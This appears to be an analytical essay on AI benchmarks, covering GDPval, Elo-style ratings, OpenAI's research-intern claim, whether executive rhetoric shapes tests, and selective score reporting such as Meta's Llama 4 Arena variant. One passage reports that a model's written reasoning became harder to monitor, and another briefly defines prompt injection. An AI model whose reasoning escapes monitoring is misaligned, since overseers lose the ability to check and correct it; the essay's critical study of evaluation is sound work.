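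Task length can't explain the result on APEX-Agents, where tasks take people two hours on average, far less than on GDPval. One difference is that a model has to find what it needs among duplicate files, half-finished projects and documents about unrelated clients, whereas GDPval supplies only the necessary files. The developers of APEX-Agents also used language models to make the tasks harder, which may have made them less typical of real work. Models had to manage 79 separate tools, and Brand and Burnham thought the models would have done better by writing code directly.

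All three tests give the model a single request, with no chance to ask what the client meant or to revise a draft. GDPval has the added weakness that scores on some tasks could rise over time even if models didn't improve. More than half of its tasks rely on web research, and about 5% assume a date that has now passed. One asks for an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, which a model may find easier now that it can look up what happened.

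Brand and Burnham also couldn't tell what OpenAI did to make graders judge like paying customers, who might care more about a wrong figure than an attractive slide. The Remote Labor Index told its graders to judge as a reasonable client would. In the 2025 result, Claude Opus 4.1 did especially well on the appearance of its documents and GPT-5 on accuracy, so stricter instructions might have changed the order.

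They concluded that progress on these benchmarks would go along with real usefulness, but that even very high scores wouldn't show that AI could do whole jobs. People would spend more of the day delegating work and checking it, as programmers already do. OpenAI similarly conceded in its launch post that "most jobs are more than just a collection of tasks". Companies have released several generations of stronger models since February, so the scores in the table are out of date, but the limits of one-shot tasks apply whichever model is tested.

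### Ratings with no human in the comparison

Artificial Analysis runs its own version, called GDPval-AA, on OpenAI's public tasks. Every model gets the same harness, with a web browser and a command line. In the original study, OpenAI tested its own models with search and coding tools and Claude through Anthropic's website. Artificial Analysis grades the work by comparing two models at a time. In the version that Brand and Burnham reviewed, Google's Gemini 3 Pro was the judge, and the comparisons didn't include the professionals' work.

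The results are Elo ratings, a system from chess that turns wins and losses between players into numbers. On the usual scale, the chance that A beats B is

1 / (1 + 10^((B's rating − A's rating) / 400)).

Claude Opus 5.5 led the November 2026 table with 1866, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a Chinese model, has a fixed rating of 1600. If Artificial Analysis uses this scale, the 266-point difference means graders should prefer Opus 5.5 about 82% of the time. The predictions depend only on the differences between ratings, so adding 500 points to every model would not change them. Artificial Analysis therefore has to fix one model's rating as a reference point for the others.

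The table has no rating for professionals, so it doesn't show whether 1866 is above or below human level. That isn't enough to call the leading model better than experts, or to convert its rating into a win-or-tie rate against them. Artificial Analysis would have to include the professionals' work in the same comparisons to establish either.

An outside company produces the ratings, so they allow a check that OpenAI's own scores don't. No OpenAI model was among the top fifteen entries in November. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that OpenAI designed the tasks to suit its own models, although a different judge and harness could also have changed the order. The top three models were within ten points of each other, and each rating had a margin of error of 25 to 27 points, so the table doesn't establish which is best.

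### The research intern, from goal to definition

Altman and Pachocki announced the research-intern goal, the step before an automated AI researcher, in a livestream on 28 October 2025. TechRadar's *OpenAI roadmap revealed* quotes Altman explaining that OpenAI would aim for the automated researcher by March 2028 and define what that meant, "rather than satisfy everyone with a definition for AGI".

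Altman and Pachocki described the goal that autumn without saying what work an intern does or how anyone would check whether it had been met. Altman thought it "plausible" that OpenAI would have an "intern-level AI research assistant" by the following September, according to Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. In a written summary, he added that it would run on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models, and that the company "may totally fail at this goal". The Decoder reported that Pachocki expected a system with a research intern's capabilities that would significantly accelerate human research.

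By March 2026, the intern goal included a task length. Heaven (2026), in *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*, described the intern as a system that could handle tasks that would take a person a few days. At about the same time, a podcast host asked Pachocki how OpenAI would know it had reached its goal. In The Transcript Desk's transcript, *OpenAI's Chief Scientist on Continual Learning Hype, RL Beyond Code*, Pachocki distinguished an intern from a full researcher by how long the system can work on its own and how specific its instructions have to be. He said an intern could take a particular idea for improving a model, or run an evaluation in a different way, but couldn't respond to a request such as "solve alignment". He didn't name a test or a score.

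In July, Noam Brown, a senior OpenAI researcher, told The Information that GPT-5.6 would be preferable to a human research intern for most tasks. This is one person's opinion, but it is the most direct comparison with a real intern that anyone at OpenAI offered.

OpenAI defined "intern" in *Research acceleration* (2026), which also announced success. An intern must be able to "carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days.

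The few days were in Heaven's account almost six months earlier, and "well-defined" matches what Pachocki had said about specific instructions, so it would be unfair to say that OpenAI invented the September definition after seeing the results. But the definition no longer mentions the hundreds of thousands of GPUs, and it doesn't require the intern to speed up research, which was Pachocki's original purpose for it. It also replaces the length of time that the system works alone, which Pachocki had emphasised in the spring, with the length of time that a person would need for the same task. An agent could satisfy the definition by finishing a task that would take a person three days in an hour, with a researcher correcting it every ten minutes, but that would hardly count as autonomous work.

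### Use and ability

OpenAI published several figures with the announcement, and most of them measure how much its staff use AI agents.

| OpenAI's figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 3.1 agent-workdays per human workday in mid-August 2026 | Use: how long agents ran |
| More than $600 of agent use a day for the median researcher | Use: what the computing would cost at public prices |
| Record number of experiments per active experimenter in August | Activity, at a time when OpenAI's computing power was also growing |
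| Rising success rates from January to July on tasks of several lengths | Ability, on the tasks that researchers chose to hand over |
| One or more human interventions in over half of successful 4–8 hour tasks | Ability, specifically how well agents work alone |

The most quoted figure, 3.1, comes from adding up the hours that agents ran, dividing by eight to get workdays, and comparing the total with the days that people worked. An agent left running for 24 hours counts as three agent-workdays. OpenAI would get close to 3.1 if everyone in its research organisation kept one agent running round the clock. Every hour counts equally, whether the agent makes no progress or finds a serious bug.

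*OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that the figure doesn't count discoveries, successful experiments or researchers' productivity, so it doesn't mean that research became three times faster. The figure does show a large change in how people at OpenAI work, since the agents' total was lower than the humans' before June.

Success rates come closer to measuring what the definition requires. OpenAI used an AI system to judge whether agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them, and grouped the tasks by how long a person would probably take. It left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. Rates generally rose between January and July. The company added that agents still needed "significant human steering", especially on harder tasks.

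The intervention figure is the most informative, and OpenAI deserves credit for publishing it. A researcher stepped in at least once in more than half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. This is consistent with the September definition, which allows for human direction, but it counts against the intern on Pachocki's earlier criterion because each intervention interrupts the agent's time working alone. Four to eight hours is also at most one working day, shorter than the few days in the definition. The post's text gives no success rate for tasks of that length.

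EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) summarises figures that OpenAI published in November. In October, agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human help, up from 23% in March, and 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks, up from 13%. That is fast progress, but a month after OpenAI announced its intern, agents still failed or needed help on about two thirds of the longer tasks. We can't compare these figures directly with the September ones because OpenAI had changed its method.

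Performance also depended heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded without help 79% of the time when monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time when writing code to run finished models. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026), published in TechRadar, made this sound worse than it was by reporting that agents "fail 75%" of the harder coding tasks. That 75% includes tasks that agents completed after a person stepped in.

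This unevenness makes a rising average hard to interpret. If researchers delegate equal numbers of monitoring and model-serving tasks, the success rates above give an average of 52%. If they then learn what agents are good at and delegate four monitoring tasks for every serving task, the average rises to about 68%, even though the agents haven't improved. OpenAI warned in November that changes in what researchers delegate could affect the figures. Its September post reported a notable increase in the use of agents for monitoring runs, which would push the average up. It also reported more delegation of long and high-level tasks, which would push the average down, and nobody outside the company can tell which effect was larger.

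OpenAI did not compare the agents with human interns, who also need steering and whose projects sometimes fail. Giving the same tasks to a group of interns and counting how often a supervisor had to help would have provided a baseline for the "over half" figure. Without one, we can't say whether the agents did better or worse than interns.

### OpenAI as its own examiner

Gear Live (2026) objected that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, "took the measurements, and published the grade". Fortune (2026) likewise reported that the company had reached its goal by its own metrics. Self-assessment doesn't make the figures false. OpenAI has records of its researchers' work that no outsider could have collected, and it published results that weaken its own claim.

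OpenAI called its measurements preliminary and expected research as a whole to speed up less than the individual figures. It explained that the amount of code is easy to count but hard to connect with progress, while success rates would be more useful but are difficult to validate. "Researcher" in these figures means anyone in the research organisation, including managers and people who maintain its infrastructure. The data cover most, but not all, use of agents. OpenAI also proposed that the law should require AI companies to track and publish their progress towards AI that improves itself.

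These caveats concern the quality of the measurements, but the larger problem is that OpenAI never set a pass mark. Its definition requires a system that "can carry out" certain tasks, without saying how often, how reliably or with how much help. An agent that completes a three-day task once in twenty attempts can carry it out in one sense, but most employers would want closer to nineteen successes. A sceptic and an enthusiast could therefore accept every number in the post and still disagree about whether OpenAI had reached its goal. An outside examiner would have had the same difficulty, even with the access to internal data that the evaluator METR received for its study of research acceleration at Anthropic.

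OpenAI could have set a pass mark without much difficulty in October 2025 by committing to a fixed set of research tasks of one to three days, a minimum share that agents had to finish, a limit on interventions and a group of human interns for comparison. It could still set one for its next goal, the automated AI researcher due in March 2028.

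## Whether executive claims shape benchmark design

OpenAI announced its research-intern goal without a test, and its 2018 definition of AGI went seven years without one. People who suspect that executives' claims shape benchmarks think the process starts with gaps like these. Their argument has four premises:

1. Executives set goals in terms that no existing test measures.
2. Benchmark authors adopt those terms.
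3. Companies promote the tests that carry them.
4. The scores support the next claim.

To show that an executive's claim shaped a benchmark, we would need to show that all four premises hold for that claim and that benchmark. Examples of each premise from different benchmarks would not be enough.

### Goals without tests

OpenAI's definition of AGI fits the first premise well. *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein et al., 2023) compared nine definitions of AGI and similar ideas, and noted that OpenAI's offers economic value as a possible yardstick. OpenAI didn't publish a set of tasks for measuring it until GDPval.

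Other executive claims don't fit this pattern. In 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, who now runs Microsoft AI, proposed a "Modern Turing Test" in which an AI would get $100,000 and several months to turn it into $1 million. Morris and colleagues disliked its focus on profit, but it had a clear pass condition. Altman's use of "PhD-level" to describe GPT-5 can't have prompted GPQA, which had already been public for more than a year and a half.

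### "Expert AGI" and the 90th percentile

The best evidence for the second premise is Baack and colleagues' close reading of the papers behind five popular benchmarks of general knowledge: MMLU, MMLU-Pro, MMMU, GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. They found that MMMU and MMLU-Pro are meant to track progress towards "Expert AGI". MMMU consists of college-level questions that combine text with images such as diagrams and sheet music, and MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU.

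"Expert AGI" is a level in a framework by Morris and colleagues, all then at Google DeepMind. They rate a system's performance against people who have the relevant skill. A "Competent" system does at least as well as the 50th percentile of those people, an "Expert" one reaches the 90th and an "Exceptional" one the 99th, while a "Superhuman" system beats everyone. They also rate generality as narrow or general. An Expert AGI would therefore match the top tenth of skilled adults on most cognitive tasks, including learning new skills. In September 2023 they rated ChatGPT "Emerging", the lowest level of AGI.

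The 90th-percentile criterion is very hard to apply, partly because evaluators have to decide who counts as skilled. For writing in English, Morris and colleagues would compare a system with literate, fluent adults, and reaching the top tenth of that group is much easier than reaching the top tenth of professional writers. They also departed from their own rule when they rated the image generator DALL-E 2 as Expert because its pictures were better than most people could draw. The rule calls for a comparison with people who can draw.

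They also left open which tasks count, what share of them a system must master and whether the people may use tools. They chose not to propose a benchmark because the work was so complex and needed many perspectives. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such criteria, Kasirzadeh and Gabriel objected to the division into narrow and general because generality comes in degrees, and proposed five levels of it.

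Locating a high percentile of skilled adults also requires testing enough people. *MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) used 90 college seniors as its human experts, three for each of 30 subjects. If the three were a random sample of the skilled people in their subject, the chance that at least one belonged to the top tenth would be 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%. A 95% chance would require 29 people per subject. The students, who could consult their textbooks, scored between 76.2% and 88.6%. These scores are useful for comparison, but they don't locate the 90th percentile of skilled adults.

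Yue and colleagues cautioned that MMMU was not a sufficient test for Expert AGI, because no MMMU score corresponds to the 90th percentile of skilled adults and an AGI would have to do more than pass college exams. But they thought an Expert AGI would need to do well on it.

### How much the term changed the tests

The MMMU paper calls college exams "a natural starting point" because the definition of Expert AGI refers to skilled adults. The benchmark includes many subjects to cover the framework's breadth and hard questions to cover its depth. This is direct evidence that the wording of a goal can influence what goes into a test.

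The dates, however, weaken the case that the framework shaped MMMU. Both came out in November 2023. By then, more than 50 students had collected about 13,000 questions for MMMU, which probably took longer than a few weeks. MMLU had also used exam questions since 2020. Yue and colleagues may have found the framework after most of the work was done and used it to explain a test they would have built anyway.

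*MMLU-Pro* is even weaker evidence that executive claims shape benchmark design. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) began with the goal of "expert-level intelligence", which they defined by the same top tenth of skilled adults. But their practical reason for building a new test was that MMLU had stopped separating models. GPT-4 scored 86.4% on MMLU in March 2023, and leading models released more than a year later scored between 86% and 87.4%.

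MMLU-Pro's main changes all dealt with faults in MMLU. It raised the number of options from four to ten, which cuts the expected score from guessing from 25% to about 10%. It also removed 5,886 questions that most of eight fairly weak models had answered correctly, added harder problems and had experts look for errors. The gap between GPT-4o and GPT-4-Turbo was one point on MMLU and nine points on the new test. None of this depends on a view about AGI. Five of the authors had also worked on MMMU, so the two papers are closer to one group using an idea twice than to two groups adopting it independently.

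Baack and colleagues argue that GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam also reflect AGI narratives, though neither cites an AGI framework. They point to the GPQA paper's interest in "narrowly superhuman" systems and to the exam's description of itself as the final one of its kind. The exam's organisers had first planned to call it "Humanity's Last Stand". These observations are reasonable, but Baack and colleagues also treat the organisers' warning that a high score would not demonstrate AGI as evidence, because its wording resembles that of Morris and colleagues. If both embracing and disclaiming the idea count as evidence, it is hard to see what could count against their reading. They found that the fifth paper, on MMLU, was concerned with knowledge rather than AGI.

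Similar language appears beyond these five. *ProBench* (2025), a set of professional tasks involving images, describes solving expert-level tasks as a milestone towards human-level general intelligence. OpenAI's phrase has also spread. *CEO-Bench* (2026), a simulation in which an AI runs a company, lists GDPval among recent benchmarks that test "economically valuable deliverables". Several groups could have chosen such ordinary words independently, but at least this phrase has a documented history inside OpenAI.

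### A shared source and two rival explanations

Executives didn't invent most of this vocabulary. Mark Gubrud used "artificial general intelligence" in a 1997 article about military technology. Shane Legg, later a founder of DeepMind, coined it again in 2001 without knowing of Gubrud's work, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026). If executives and test authors both took their terms from research papers, they would use similar language even if neither had influenced the other.

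This objection is strong for MMMU and MMLU-Pro, which cite a paper rather than an interview or a launch event. But the distinction between researchers and executives is not always clear. VentureBeat's *Here is how far we are to achieving AGI, according to DeepMind* identifies Legg, a co-author of *Levels of AGI*, as Google DeepMind's Chief AGI Scientist. The paper defines stages on the way to AGI, which his employer was trying to build. MMMU therefore shows that a company's researchers influenced a university-led benchmark, which is a narrower finding than showing that an executive's public claim did.

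Saturation of older benchmarks is a rival explanation to executive claims, and clearly the better one for MMLU-Pro. Customers may also want tests that resemble their own work, since a firm choosing an AI agent to prepare accounts will learn little from a physics exam. Baack and colleagues found that all 12 benchmarks of strategic planning in their dataset dated from 2025, and that companies increasingly highlighted tests of agents that year, as they were bringing agents to market. These findings fit commercial demand at least as well as they fit AGI rhetoric.

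Neither saturation nor customer demand fully explains GDPval. Saturation would explain a harder test, and customer demand would explain a test of office work, but OpenAI chose the sectors by their share of GDP and the occupations by total pay. To reflect its customers' needs, it could have sampled the work they asked for, much as the Remote Labor Index used jobs that clients had already paid for. The AGI definition, which refers to most economically valuable work, is a more natural source for GDPval's design, though not the only possible one, since pay is also a sensible way for an economist to decide which jobs matter.

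### Promotion and the next claim

About three quarters of the 2025 release announcements in Baack and colleagues' data highlighted at least one of the five benchmarks they read closely. It is much less clear that companies promote these benchmarks because of their AGI language. MMMU and MMLU-Pro both use such language, but MMMU ranked second in popularity among Western companies and 30th among Chinese ones, while MMLU-Pro ranked seventh among Western companies and second among Chinese ones. The most popular benchmark overall was AIME 2025, a mathematics competition for school students.

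Companies can also describe existing benchmarks in their own terms. LiveCodeBench tests programming, but only 53.7% of the announcements presented it that way, and several companies classified it as a reasoning test. A company that can relabel a test has little need for the test's authors to adopt its terms, so the third premise looks strongest for tests that a company builds itself, such as GDPval.

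On the last premise, Branford and Kraft argue in *The Benchmark Trap* that benchmarks turn a limited technical performance into public evidence of something larger, such as "reasoning". They concede that widespread intentional misconduct is hard, if not impossible, to prove. Baack and colleagues similarly argue that when a company highlights tests meant to track AGI, it implies that its model is closer to replacing human workers. Both arguments concern what audiences are likely to infer. To establish the premise, we would need examples of executives using particular scores to justify a larger claim.

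The closest example is the "PhD-level" claim. OpenAI used GPQA Diamond in 2024 to compare its o1 model with PhDs, and Altman made a much broader comparison the following year. But GPQA predates both claims, so it fails the first two premises. GDPval probably satisfies the first three, but when OpenAI announced that it had built a research intern, it relied instead on records of its own staff's use of agents. None of the benchmarks discussed here clearly satisfies all four premises.

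### Tests built to challenge claims

Sceptical researchers have also influenced the companies. François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, published the first ARC puzzles in 2019. He argued that skill at a particular task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can produce such skill with enough training data. Each ARC puzzle therefore has its own rule, which the solver must work out from a few examples. Chollet was challenging a habit of the whole field rather than a particular executive's boast, and ChatGPT was still three years away. Morris and colleagues later cited his work when they made learning new skills essential to generality, so a test's author helped shape a company's definition. OpenAI now quotes the foundation behind the puzzles in its release posts.

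Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) had a different motivation for *Agents' Last Exam*. They argued that AI had passed one celebrated benchmark after another with surprisingly little effect on the economy. Their team, led from the University of California, Berkeley, worked with more than 250 industry experts to build 1,490 tasks in 55 fields. The experts contributed projects they had already completed, many of which took days or weeks. The team keeps about 90% of the tasks private to limit contamination.

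The strongest setup in June 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in its Codex coding agent, scored 82% on Terminal-Bench, an established test of command-line work, but fully completed 24% of the tasks on the public part of Agents' Last Exam. Full completion is a strict standard, and on the exam's easiest tier the same setup met it on 38.1% of the tasks but averaged 64.7 out of 100 with partial credit. Companies have released stronger models since then.

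Sun and colleagues emphasise that agents fully completed fewer than 1% of the hardest tasks on average, but this figure is less informative than it looks because they describe that tier as the tasks on which most agents score zero. The GPT-5.5 setup completed 22.7% of the tier with at least one task from every field, which is a more useful result.

They also report that their exam covers all 55 fields and that GDPval covers only 16. But they defined the 55 fields themselves, so their exam was bound to cover them all.

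The grading method also limits which tasks the benchmark can include. Scripts check most of the work, which makes scores cheaper and easier to reproduce than GDPval's expert judgements, but every task needs a result that a script can check. The team would accept a request to reproduce an existing game but reject "Design an RPG game with monsters", which is the kind of work clients usually want when they pay a game designer.

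Although the exam challenges the significance of companies' scores, its authors use the companies' vocabulary. They describe the tasks as "economically valuable" and hope to close the gap between benchmarks and "GDP relevant impact". They also write that saturating the exam would show that AI could do professional work well enough for industry to adopt it, a claim that a company could quote if its model reached 95%.

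*A Definition of AGI*, published by Hendrycks, Song and colleagues in October 2025, proposes a way to score progress toward AGI. It defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, a different standard from the top tenth of skilled adults. It divides cognition into ten areas weighted at 10% each, following a psychological theory of human abilities. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%, with serious weaknesses in storing long-term memories. Altman had called GPT-5 an expert in anything two months before the paper appeared.

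Equal weights are simple but hard to justify. A system with full marks in nine areas and none in memory would score 90%, though it might be useless for any job that takes longer than a day. The critics are also a small group. Dawn Song worked on both this definition and Agents' Last Exam, and Dan Hendrycks led MMLU, so some of the people who challenge companies' claims also wrote the tests that companies often quote.

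One of the most demanding proposals came from an executive, Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis. In February 2026, as Asia Business Daily's *DeepMind CEO* reported, he suggested training an AI only on knowledge available up to 1911 and seeing whether it could derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. He had raised a similar idea in an earlier interview, quoted in *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, saying that the ability to form new scientific hypotheses was something he "always had as a benchmark for AGI".

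Researchers can already train models on old text. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) presented one trained on nothing written after 1930. A 1911 version would have much less text to learn from, and its developers would have to keep out every later document, since a single misdated physics textbook could reveal the answer.

Success on the 1911 test would be extraordinary, but even a clean failure would show little, because almost every human physicist of 1911 would have failed too. Morris and colleagues propose a more sensible rule, that a system falls short of AGI if it can't do things that people typically can. Hassabis's forecast seems to use a similar standard. *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that he described AGI as human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. A system could meet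 that description and still fail the 1911 test.

### Which came first

| Claim or term | Test or measurement | Which came first |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI defines AGI by "economically valuable work", 2018 | GDPval, September 2025 | Claim, by seven years |
| OpenAI compares o1 with PhDs, September 2024; Altman calls GPT-5 a "PhD-level expert", August 2025 | GPQA, 2023 | Test |
| Google DeepMind researchers define "Expert AGI", November 2023 | MMMU, November 2023 | Same month |
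| The same definition | MMLU-Pro, June 2024 | Term, by seven months |
| Altman calls GPT-5 a "PhD-level expert", August 2025 | *A Definition of AGI*, October 2025 | Claim, by two months |
| OpenAI announces the research-intern goal, October 2025 | OpenAI's figures on its agents, September 2026 | Claim, by eleven months |

The GPQA row shows that the exam came before Altman's remark about GPT-5, so the remark can't have led to it. This reasoning is safest when outsiders wrote the test, because a company's staff may build a test for a claim they know an executive is about to make, and the test may then appear before the claim.

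An executive claim made before a benchmark may have influenced it, but the order alone doesn't show that it did. In the seven years between OpenAI's charter and GDPval, language models went from barely writing a coherent page to drafting legal briefs. In 2018, every model would have scored near zero on a test of professional work, so OpenAI had a good reason to wait regardless of its charter. Publication dates also don't show when a project began. *A Definition of AGI* has thirty-three authors, some of whom may have started on it before Altman spoke about GPT-5.

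Early drafts would be much better evidence than dates. OpenAI could largely settle the question for GDPval by publishing the project's first proposal, which would show whether its staff started from the charter, customer requests or the need for something harder than exams.

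## Which benchmarks companies choose to report

A company can influence what its scores seem to show without helping to design any test, because it decides which results to publish. Suppose a developer runs its new model and an equally good rival model on twenty benchmarks. By luck, the new model will score higher on about ten. If the release post includes only those ten, the new model will appear to be better on every benchmark, although every number is correct.

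Selective reporting means choosing which benchmarks to report based on the results. It is easy to confuse with three other practices. The first is reporting a false score, such as 85 for a model that scored 80. Outsiders can catch a false score by rerunning the test, but a rerun would not expose selective reporting. The second is honest specialisation. A company that sells a programming model may report only programming tests because they suit the product, and it would do so whatever the results. The third is dropping a saturated test, which does little harm.

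Selective reporting differs from the last two because the result itself affects the decision to publish. Outsiders can seldom see how a company decided, so it helps when the company gives its reasons. In the GPT-5.5 system card, OpenAI explains its choice for one group of safety tests: the older tests had become "relatively saturated", so it built harder ones from cases that its existing models handled badly.

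### What release posts contained in 2025

Baack and colleagues made the most thorough count of the benchmarks companies report. They read the announcements of 139 models released in 2025 by eleven developers: Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, xAI, Mistral, the Allen Institute for AI, and the Chinese companies Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek and Z.ai. They recorded by hand every benchmark mentioned and found 231 different ones. About one in five releases mentioned no benchmarks.

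Of the 231 benchmarks, 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one developer's posts, and 89 (38.5%) were reported for only one model. Even the most common benchmark, AIME 2025, was missing from more than half of the announcements, and the tenth most common appeared in about a quarter. A reader comparing two companies' models from their posts alone would often find few tests in common.

Some of this fragmentation has innocent causes. The dataset includes models that generate images, sound and video, and the developer of a speech model has no reason to report a coding test. More than a quarter of the benchmarks came out during 2025, so other developers had less than a year to adopt them. The dataset also lists AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 as separate benchmarks. The 63.2% figure is therefore good evidence that models are hard to compare, but it doesn't show how often companies hide bad results.

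Companies also disagreed about what a given test measures, and sometimes a single company classified the same test differently in different releases. xAI listed the programming test LiveCodeBench under "Coding" in one release and "Cost-efficient Intelligence" in another. Alibaba variously listed it under following instructions, "post-training" and "text". A reader who sees a high score for "reasoning" in one post and for "coding" in another may not realise that both scores come from the same questions.

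Developers had wholly or partly created 36 of the benchmarks, which they then used on their own models. OpenAI alone highlighted ten that it had made. The practice seems to be growing, since 19 of the 36 came out in 2025, but the figures leave out older in-house tests that companies had stopped highlighting before that year.

Evidence that a benchmark is flawed doesn't seem to stop companies from reporting it. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reported that about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions in the text-only part of Humanity's Last Exam had answers that conflicted with published research. More than 60% of the exam's mentions in release posts came after that report. But the exam was only a few months old in July, and new benchmarks usually take time to spread, so even more companies might have reported it without the criticism.

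None of the 231 benchmarks that companies advertised tested for bias, harmful behaviour or security problems such as prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model reads. Baack and colleagues acknowledge that companies usually put such results in system cards, which the study left out.

That has since changed, at least at OpenAI. The September 2026 post for GPT-6 Astra has an alignment table with six rows, four of which OpenAI labels "internal". Only one row includes competitors' scores. It measures how often a model caused unintended harm while operating a computer. Astra did best, at 2.4% against 9.5% for Claude Fable 5.1. The main alignment result that got worse was that Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than its predecessor's. The post mentions this in a paragraph without numbers, but not in the table.

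The study covers only one year, so it can't show whether fragmentation is getting worse. One author assigned the benchmarks to categories such as "coding" or "reasoning", although the others reviewed the assignments. The choice of categories could affect the findings about subjects and labels, but not the counts of developers and releases.

A more important limit is that the dataset contains only what companies published. *GardenBench* (Cummins-Mburu, Garcia Mejia and colleagues, 2026) cites the study to support the claim that developers publish the tests on which their models do well and leave out the rest. Baack and colleagues had no access to unpublished results, so they couldn't have established this, though it is a reasonable suspicion.

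### Whether the published numbers are accurate

The choice of tests would be a minor problem if companies regularly published false scores. Epoch AI checked published scores on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science exam, by comparing them with its own runs of the best model it had tested from each of eight developers.

| Model | Published score | Epoch AI's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
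| GPT-5 | 85.7% | 84.5% | +1.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9% | 73.2% | +1.7 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5% | 71.7% | −0.2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8% | 67.0% | +2.8 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5% | 87.0% | +0.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4% | 84.8% | +1.6 |
| Qwen 3 | 71.1% | 70.7% | +0.4 |
| Mistral Large | 48.6% | 51.3% | −2.7 |

None of the differences was statistically significant, and Epoch AI concluded that systematic overestimation is probably rare. Mistral had not published a score, so its figure comes from another tester whose result the company endorsed. The published score was higher for six of the other seven models, and the average difference across all seven was 1.1 points in the companies' favour. We would expect a small difference in that direction if companies try harder than outsiders to get the best from their own models.

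The comparison can't detect small exaggerations. Epoch AI's standard errors run from 2.0 to 3.2 points, so a company would have to inflate its score by about four to six points for the test to detect it. Using these standard errors also makes the test too lenient. Most of the uncertainty in a GPQA score comes from the choice of 198 questions, and the companies and Epoch AI used the same ones, so two honest measurements should agree more closely than the standard errors suggest.

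It would still be hard to argue that these eight companies made up their GPQA results, which fits Chan's view that outright fraud is rare. We can't assume the same of other benchmarks. Cummins-Mburu and colleagues mention that outside testers measured a Gemini model at 65.2% on MMLU, where Google had reported 71.8%. Part of that gap may come from differences in how the two teams ran the test.

An accurate score can also mislead because of its context. In one of Chan's two examples from 2024, OpenAI's announcement of GPT-4o used only six of the ten standard tests that Anthropic had used for Claude 3 two months earlier. Chan wondered whether GPT-4o had done worse than Claude on the other four but didn't have the scores to check.

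In the other example, Anthropic compared Claude 3 Opus with the scores OpenAI had published a year earlier for the original GPT-4, although OpenAI had since released the stronger GPT-4 Turbo. Opus beat the original GPT-4 on every test in that comparison, but it lost to GPT-4 Turbo on more than half of the tests for which Chan could find both scores. Chan still thought Opus was slightly better than GPT-4 Turbo, and Anthropic did add a footnote about higher GPT-4 results.

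### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

Meta's Llama 4 Maverick passed Epoch AI's check, and it is also the subject of the best-documented case of a company choosing which results to make public.

Chatbot Arena is a website where anyone can type a request and get answers from two unnamed models. The visitor votes for the better answer and only then learns which model wrote each one. A statistical method, the Bradley–Terry model, turns millions of these votes into a score for each model, much like an Elo rating. Since the questions come from the public and change constantly, models can't memorise them. This made the leaderboard very influential, and companies had reason to announce a first place on it.

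When Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025, it advertised a high Arena score for Maverick. The score came from "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", which was not the version that people could download. LMArena, which operates the site, soon objected. According to *If the Benchmark Model Is Different, the Benchmark Is Lying* (2026), LMArena said that Meta's reading of its policy did not match what LMArena expected, and that Meta should have made it clearer that this was a customised model, optimised for human preference. When LMArena scored the public version, that version ranked below the older models GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, as Wiggers reported in *Meta's Llama 4 Maverick ranks below older rival AI models*.

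Meta replied that it experiments with many variants, that this one was optimised for chat, and that it looked forward to seeing what developers did with the open model. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* called the reply evasive but conceded that the benchmark site's rules didn't forbid customised models and that the model's name included the word "Experimental". But Meta hadn't pointed out that the score didn't apply to the model it was giving away, which developers would have needed to know when choosing a model.

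Meta also faced the more serious charge of having trained Llama 4 on benchmark questions. Its vice-president for generative AI, Ahmad Al-Dahle, called this "simply not true", as quoted in ITPro's *Meta executive denies hyping up Llama 4 benchmark scores*. Nine months later, Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the *Financial Times* that the "results were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*. This doesn't contradict Al-Dahle's denial, which was about training on benchmark questions rather than the choice of models. LeCun was leaving to found his own company and was harshly critical of Meta's AI work, so he was not a neutral source, but the two versions of Maverick confirm that Meta used different models for different benchmarks.

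*The Benchmark Trap* calls this "admitted manipulation". That goes too far if it implies that Meta admitted anything, since the remark came from a departing employee. Branford and Kraft's broader argument doesn't depend on an admission. They think benchmarking does harm mainly through normal practices that each participant can defend, such as trying out several variants before a launch.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that companies commonly tested unnamed model variants on Arena without having to release them or publish their scores. The researchers analysed about two million votes on 243 models and collected a sample of battles between January and March 2025. They counted 10 unnamed variants from Google and 27 from Meta, or 43 from Meta when they included the site's separate leaderboard for images. They found none from academic laboratories in the sample,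 and inferred that only certain companies knew they could test this way.

Several of the researchers disclosed that they worked for Cohere, a competitor whose models ranked below those of the largest companies. The researchers never saw the scores of Meta's 27 variants, so we can't tell whether the version of Maverick on the leaderboard scored highest, or how many of the variants were versions of Maverick.

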